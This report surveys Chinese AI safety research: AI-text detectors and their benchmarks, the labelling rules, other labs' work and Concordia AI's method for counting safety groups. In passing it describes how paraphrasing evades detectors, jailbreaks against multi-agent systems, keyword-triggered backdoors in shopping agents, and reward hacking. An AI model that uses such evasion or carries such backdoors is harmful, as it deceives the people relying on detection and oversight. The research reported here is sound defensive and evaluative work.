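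Most of the signal comes from the second half of a text, since the same measurements on the first half of EvoBench texts scored only 0.636. This makes the method unreliable on short texts. Nearly all the EvoBench sources on which it scored below 0.70 had texts averaging fewer than 100 tokens. On the short outputs of Google's FLAN-T5 models it scored 0.35, worse than guessing, because it ranked human text as more machine-like than the models' text.

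### An independent test on Chinese text

Most of the evidence so far comes from the group that built the detectors, and nearly all of it is on English text. *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful outside check. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, collected 12,997 Chinese texts written by people and 115,613 generated by nine models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao. The prompts imitate real requests, such as writing a news story from a headline or an essay from a university entrance exam question.

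| AUROC by detector | Film reviews | Exam essays | Questions and answers | News | Academic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average log-probability alone | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| LAPD | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Fast-DetectGPT did much worse than in its original tests. On average, it lost to the simple log-probability measure that it had beaten on English. LAPD, the strongest detector overall, shares several authors with the benchmark, so its result needs independent confirmation. ReMoDetect, a trained detector with different authors, did nearly as well as LAPD and also beat Fast-DetectGPT by a wide margin on average.

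The low scores may be partly due to the language model that supplied the probabilities rather than the formula. Qing and colleagues used fixed reference models for all the zero-shot detectors, and they note that scores fall when the reference model differs from the model that wrote the text. Users face the same problem in practice because they don't know which model wrote a text.

### Paraphrasing, newer models and mixed authorship

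The easiest way to evade a detector is to have another program reword the text. When Bao and colleagues paraphrased ChatGPT's output, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.87, while DetectGPT's fell to 0.51. Randomly swapping neighbouring words had a similar effect. The paraphrasing test was mild, because the paraphraser reworded each sentence in isolation and left some passages hard to follow, whereas a modern chatbot could rewrite the whole passage fluently.

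One answer is to look for the paraphrasing itself. For *Spotting AI's Touch* (2024), Yafu Li and others made 54,616 texts in which a machine had reworded between one and ten consecutive sentences, and trained a detector to score each sentence for signs of rewording. With the threshold set to flag 1% of untouched sentences, it detected 69% of reworded ones. Its success depends on the contrast with the surrounding text, as a version given only the reworded sentences detected 33%.

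Putting a filter that detects reworded sentences in front of MAGE's detector raised the share of paraphrased machine texts caught from 37% to 79%, with no increase in false alarms. The filter may help less against an attacker who uses a different paraphraser, because the researchers used GPT-3.5 both to train it and to paraphrase the test texts. When they switched to GPT-4 as the paraphraser in a separate test, the share of reworded sentences caught fell from 69% to 47%.

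Detectors may also do worse on newer models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.94 on text from Llama 3 but only 0.75 on text from GPT-4o. Qing and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was the hardest of their nine models to detect. All of these models are old as of December 2026. However, newer models have not always been harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT did better on ChatGPT than on the older GPT-3, perhaps because training on human feedback pushes a model towards more probable words.

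The group's *Glimpse* (2024) helps with the shortage of good reference models by letting Fast-DetectGPT use probabilities from a stronger commercial model. Companies usually disclose the probabilities of only a few likely tokens, so the method estimates the rest. For example, if a company discloses that "Joe", "Biden" and "Donald" have probabilities of 37%, 24% and 11% after the word "President", Glimpse has to spread the remaining 28% over every other token. The method can't help if the difference between human and machine writing disappears.

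Many texts now combine human and AI writing. A student may write an essay and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, or let the chatbot write it and change a few lines. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared stylistic features across five subjects and eight models, and found a stable pattern when AI wrote the text but not when it edited. Scoring each sentence separately, as Li's paraphrase detector does, is a sensible response because it can show which sentences AI probably wrote or changed. A teacher or editor still has to decide how much AI help is acceptable.

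### False accusations

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of the stories written by ChatGPT. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by a chatbot, and the detector does equally well on them. It would catch about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the 950 human-written essays, so nearly one in five accusations would be false. If the university accepted a 10% false alarm rate to catch 98% of the chatbot-written essays, about two thirds of the accusations would be false.

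Bao and colleagues acknowledge that detectors of this kind may wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers, citing a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and others. This makes sense given how the detectors work, because a learner with a smaller vocabulary tends to use common, predictable words. Bao and colleagues suggest using language models trained on more varied text, which might reduce the bias, but they did not test this. A stricter threshold would protect more honest writers but miss more cheating. At any threshold, a high score is a reason to look at drafts or talk to the student, but it is not enough evidence to punish anyone.

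### Detection as a safeguard

When the group released CycleResearcher, the system that writes machine-learning papers with invented results, it included a detection tool that uses its own Fast-DetectGPT as a safeguard. Conferences could screen submissions with the tool but don't have to, and an author could paraphrase the paper first. Withholding the writing module, as the group later did with DeepScientist, is a stronger precaution.

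China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, also give detection a role, but they rely mainly on labels that AI companies attach to their systems' output. Text, images, audio and video that could mislead the public must carry a label that people can notice. Files also need a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. The rules encourage but do not require watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content itself. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

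Online platforms then have to check what people post:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell readers so.
- If the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must mark it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI generation, it must mark the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

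Detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT could supply the "other traces", although the rules don't prescribe a method. Detectors matter more for text than for images or video, because copying a chatbot's answer into a post doesn't carry over the file's metadata. If the user also deletes the visible label and doesn't declare that the text is AI-generated, the platform has little evidence except what a detector or a watermark provides. Fast-DetectGPT scores between 0.70 and 0.90 on Chinese text, so it could support a label of "suspected" at most.

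## The group beside larger Chinese laboratories, and how observers describe the field

Platforms would have to do much less guessing about whether text is machine-written if the companies running the models agreed to watermark it. Fudan NLP, the natural language processing laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, has published work on how to add these watermarks. Of the Chinese groups that observers count as safety laboratories, it is probably the most like WestlakeNLP, since both are university language laboratories with an interest in machine-written text.

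Zhou, Ng and Tse surveyed such groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which they wrote for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and advises companies and officials on it.

### What the other laboratories study

Fudan NLP studies what models do as well as what they write. Its ToolSword framework tests safety when a model uses outside tools, since a chatbot connected to a computer can delete the wrong files itself rather than just give bad advice about which ones to delete. Fudan researchers have also worked on unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a trained model) and on getting AI agents to follow social norms. With the Shanghai AI Laboratory, they built Flames, which tests models for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. In issue 315 of *ChinAI*, his newsletter on Chinese AI, Jeffrey Ding picked Flames as one of three key Chinese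 safety benchmarks.

TSAIL, the Statistical AI and Learning Group, is one of several groups at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It works on robustness, as WestlakeNLP and MSRA did, but with different targets. With the company RealAI, it used altered images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. It also built a team of chatbots that tries to jailbreak systems made of several cooperating agents. When the chatbots succeed, the agents do something harmful, whereas a successful attack in the Westlake and MSRA tests usually produced a wrong label on a review or a pair of questions.

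Huang Minlie leads another Tsinghua group, which published a test of AI agents in December 2024. Huang's team ran 16 agents through 2,000 cases in simulated settings, and none scored above 60% for safety.

Yang Yaodong of Peking University works on alignment as safety researchers use the term, including weak-to-strong correction, in which a smaller model learns to correct a larger model's answers. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are, and this kind of correction would be a start. Other Peking University researchers, working with WeChat AI, planted backdoors in agents. An agent with a backdoor might shop normally until a request contains a certain word, then always buy the same brand. Zhou and colleagues report that these attacks had substantial success against agents that shop online or use tools.

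The Shanghai AI Laboratory differs most from WestlakeNLP because it tests for dangerous capabilities directly. Its SALAD-Bench includes more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, malware and psychological manipulation. Its researchers also rewrote ordinary requests as computer code to see whether safety training still worked.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a risk management framework for frontier models, and the laboratory tested recent models against it. The framework sets yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, beyond which developers should stop. The tests covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for biological and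 chemical risks.

Those models are old now. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

WestlakeNLP came closest to this kind of work when it asked DeepScientist to develop computer viruses. The underlying models refused, so the test did not show whether they could have written a working virus.

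The Shanghai laboratory builds models as well as doing safety research. When it released InternLM2, it claimed that its training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. Zhou and colleagues found no account of how the laboratory had measured this, and the laboratory's published benchmarks mainly tested performance. So in early 2024, its safety research was much more advanced than the safety testing of its own models.

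### Influence on policy

Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also have influence that WestlakeNLP lacks. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an international summit in France (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes CnAISDA as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up.

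China's new AI safety institute was initially less of an institution than its name suggests. DigiChina, Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy, describes it in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* as a consortium of existing research bodies, with Tsinghua as the main contact. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office. The association's new website was only in English and had many broken links.

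In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. There the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Technical standards are a more direct route to influence. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *AI Safety in China #26*, another issue of Concordia's newsletter, lists vice-chairs from bodies such as China's national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's evaluation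 results. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails for AI systems.

One of these standards, which TC260 finished in February 2024, required developers to test at least 4,000 samples of their training data, 96% of which had to comply. It mentioned deception, self-replication and weapons as long-term risks but set no concrete measures against them. A chair whose laboratory has tests for such risks is well placed to help develop those measures. WestlakeNLP's best chance of a practical role is a more modest one, supplying detectors for the labelling rules.

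### How Concordia AI counts safety groups

For the 2024 survey, Concordia collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only those on frontier models, a category that included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but not GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues admit that this left out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models.

Concordia then sorted the papers into four broad categories:

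- Alignment, or controlling what AI systems tend to do and making it benefit society.
- Robustness, or resilience to outside disturbance.
- Systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse, and also includes deepfake detection and watermarking.
- Monitoring, which includes testing for hazardous capabilities and explaining what happens inside a model.

A group counted as "key" if at least one member was an anchor author on at least three of the papers. Anchor authors are the last two or three people listed on a paper, and in this field they usually guide the research.

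Eleven groups qualified. Zhou and colleagues name ten of them in their slides:

| Institution | Key groups named |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua | THUNLP; Huang Minlie's group |
| Peking University | Yang Yaodong's group; Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Generative AI Research Lab; AI Security Lab |
| Fudan University | Fudan NLP |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory as a whole |
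| Companies | MSRA; ByteDance's Responsible AI team |

The slides do not identify the eleventh, but they do not mention Westlake anywhere.

THUNLP and Fudan NLP are both on the list, so being a language laboratory clearly did not rule a group out. MSRA is also listed, but Zhou and colleagues describe its library of safety guidelines for models and its study of AI misuse in chemistry, not the robustness benchmarks it wrote with Westlake's Zhang.

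### Would Westlake qualify?

Yue Zhang is the last author of MAGE, Fast-DetectGPT and PandaLM. All three appeared as preprints inside Concordia's dates, so at first sight Zhang has the three papers needed. Their subjects complicate this, and a fourth paper, PromptRobust, turns out to matter:

| Paper | Preprint | Zhang's place among the authors | Nearest category | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
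| MAGE | May 2023 | Last | Systemic safety | Probably |
| Fast-DetectGPT | October 2023 | Last | Systemic safety | Probably |
| PandaLM | June 2023 | Last | Monitoring | Probably not |
| PromptRobust | June 2023 | Third from last | Robustness | Arguably |

The two detection papers fit systemic safety well. MAGE's original title included "Deepfake Text Detection". Both papers include text from ChatGPT or GPT-4, which were frontier models at the time. A strict reader could still object that the detectors are small models and that small models generated many of the texts.

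PandaLM is a much weaker candidate for frontier safety research. Concordia's evaluations category covers tests for hazardous capabilities, whereas PandaLM judges which of two answers to an everyday request is better. Safety researchers could also use a judge model, but it would be odd to call PandaLM frontier safety research for that reason alone.

Whether WestlakeNLP is a key group therefore depends on PromptRobust, which measures how altered instructions affect models including ChatGPT and GPT-4. That is almost literally resilience to outside disturbance. Counting the last three names on a paper as anchor authors gives Zhang three papers and makes WestlakeNLP a key group, while counting only the last two gives Zhang two papers, too few for the group to qualify.

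The group might qualify on a literal reading, but it could be missing from the ten for several reasons. Concordia may have used the narrower count of authors, or judged that detection papers did not really study frontier models. People also had to find and select the papers, and they could easily overlook work not presented as safety research. Zhu and colleagues explicitly distinguish PromptRobust from such research, so leaving it out would be reasonable.

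The rule is also a crude measure of commitment. Laboratory heads often put their names on most of their students' papers, so a prolific one could reach three safety papers without deciding to work on safety. A young researcher who wrote two excellent papers on deception and nothing else would not qualify.

### Earlier and later counts

Concordia's first edition, in October 2023, listed 13 groups under a looser standard. For the 2024 edition, it dropped five of them for publishing too little relevant work, merged two that Huang Minlie led, and added four. The fall from 13 groups to 11 therefore reflects the stricter standard more than the state of Chinese research, which was growing. Output averaged 6 frontier safety papers a month over seven months, then nearly 15 a month over the six months before the 2024 edition.

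Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), counted 24 key groups by December of that year. Five were company laboratories, up from two in May. Part of the increase may be due to the method, because Concordia kept the April 2023 starting date and the three-paper threshold, which gave researchers seven more months to reach it.

The longer period also strengthens Westlake's case because it includes *Spotting AI's Touch*, a May 2024 paper on detecting sentences that a model has reworded, with Zhang as last author. With MAGE and Fast-DetectGPT, the group has three detection papers, so the case no longer depends on PromptRobust. If Concordia accepts detectors as frontier safety research, WestlakeNLP should have qualified by the end of 2024.

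The 2026 edition appeared in July. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main figures: 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written roughly one paper in ten. This article and the review of 2024 give totals without listing the groups, so neither shows whether Westlake had joined them.

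Concordia is well informed, but it also takes part in the field it describes. It has run a fellowship to bring people into safety research, sits on an industry safety committee, and wrote the 2025 risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), though the two agreed the fee in advance, regardless of the results, and DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. These ties give Concordia no obvious reason to leave out Westlake, but they are a reason to be careful with its optimism about the field as a whole, such as its 2024 prediction that research quality would keep improving.

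### Descriptions from outside China

In a February 2022 talk, a Concordia analyst said that many researchers in China preferred robustness and interpretability to goal specification, the problem of giving an AI system the right aims. This description still circulates and may seem to fit Westlake well, but the analyst was not talking about Westlake. Since the remark came from Concordia, it is also not really a Western judgement.

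It is also out of date. By May 2024 alignment was the most common subject in Concordia's collection, and interpretability was rare. Some of that reversal is artificial, because Concordia had excluded small models, which much interpretability research uses, and because "alignment" also covers routine training on human preferences. But the subjects had also changed. By 2024 Tianjin University's language laboratory was testing models for power-seeking and self-awareness, and *AI Safety in China #21* covers Chinese papers on deception by AI systems.

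Western accounts pay more attention to institutions and companies than to university papers. The Carnegie Endowment sees more concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks, alongside heavy investment in developing and spreading AI. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. Companies may have run other tests privately, but the figures are still a reason not to judge the safety of Chinese AI products by the number of Chinese safety papers.

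Money may help explain why universities dominate the research. Nick Corvino argues in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Corvino also thinks the rules for non-profits favour established institutions. If so, a professor with state grants and doctoral students can take up a safety question far more easily than an independent researcher can, even if safety is not the laboratory's main interest.

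The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, comes closest to addressing whether reliability testing counts as safety evaluation. Its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, as highly relevant to the work of safety institutes. IAPS lists Adversarial GLUE, which measures how well models cope with altered text, among the platform's safety benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, they took five of their six sets of altered text from Adversarial GLUE. IAPS was writing about the platform, not the study, but by its usage the ChatGPT study would also be a safety evaluation.
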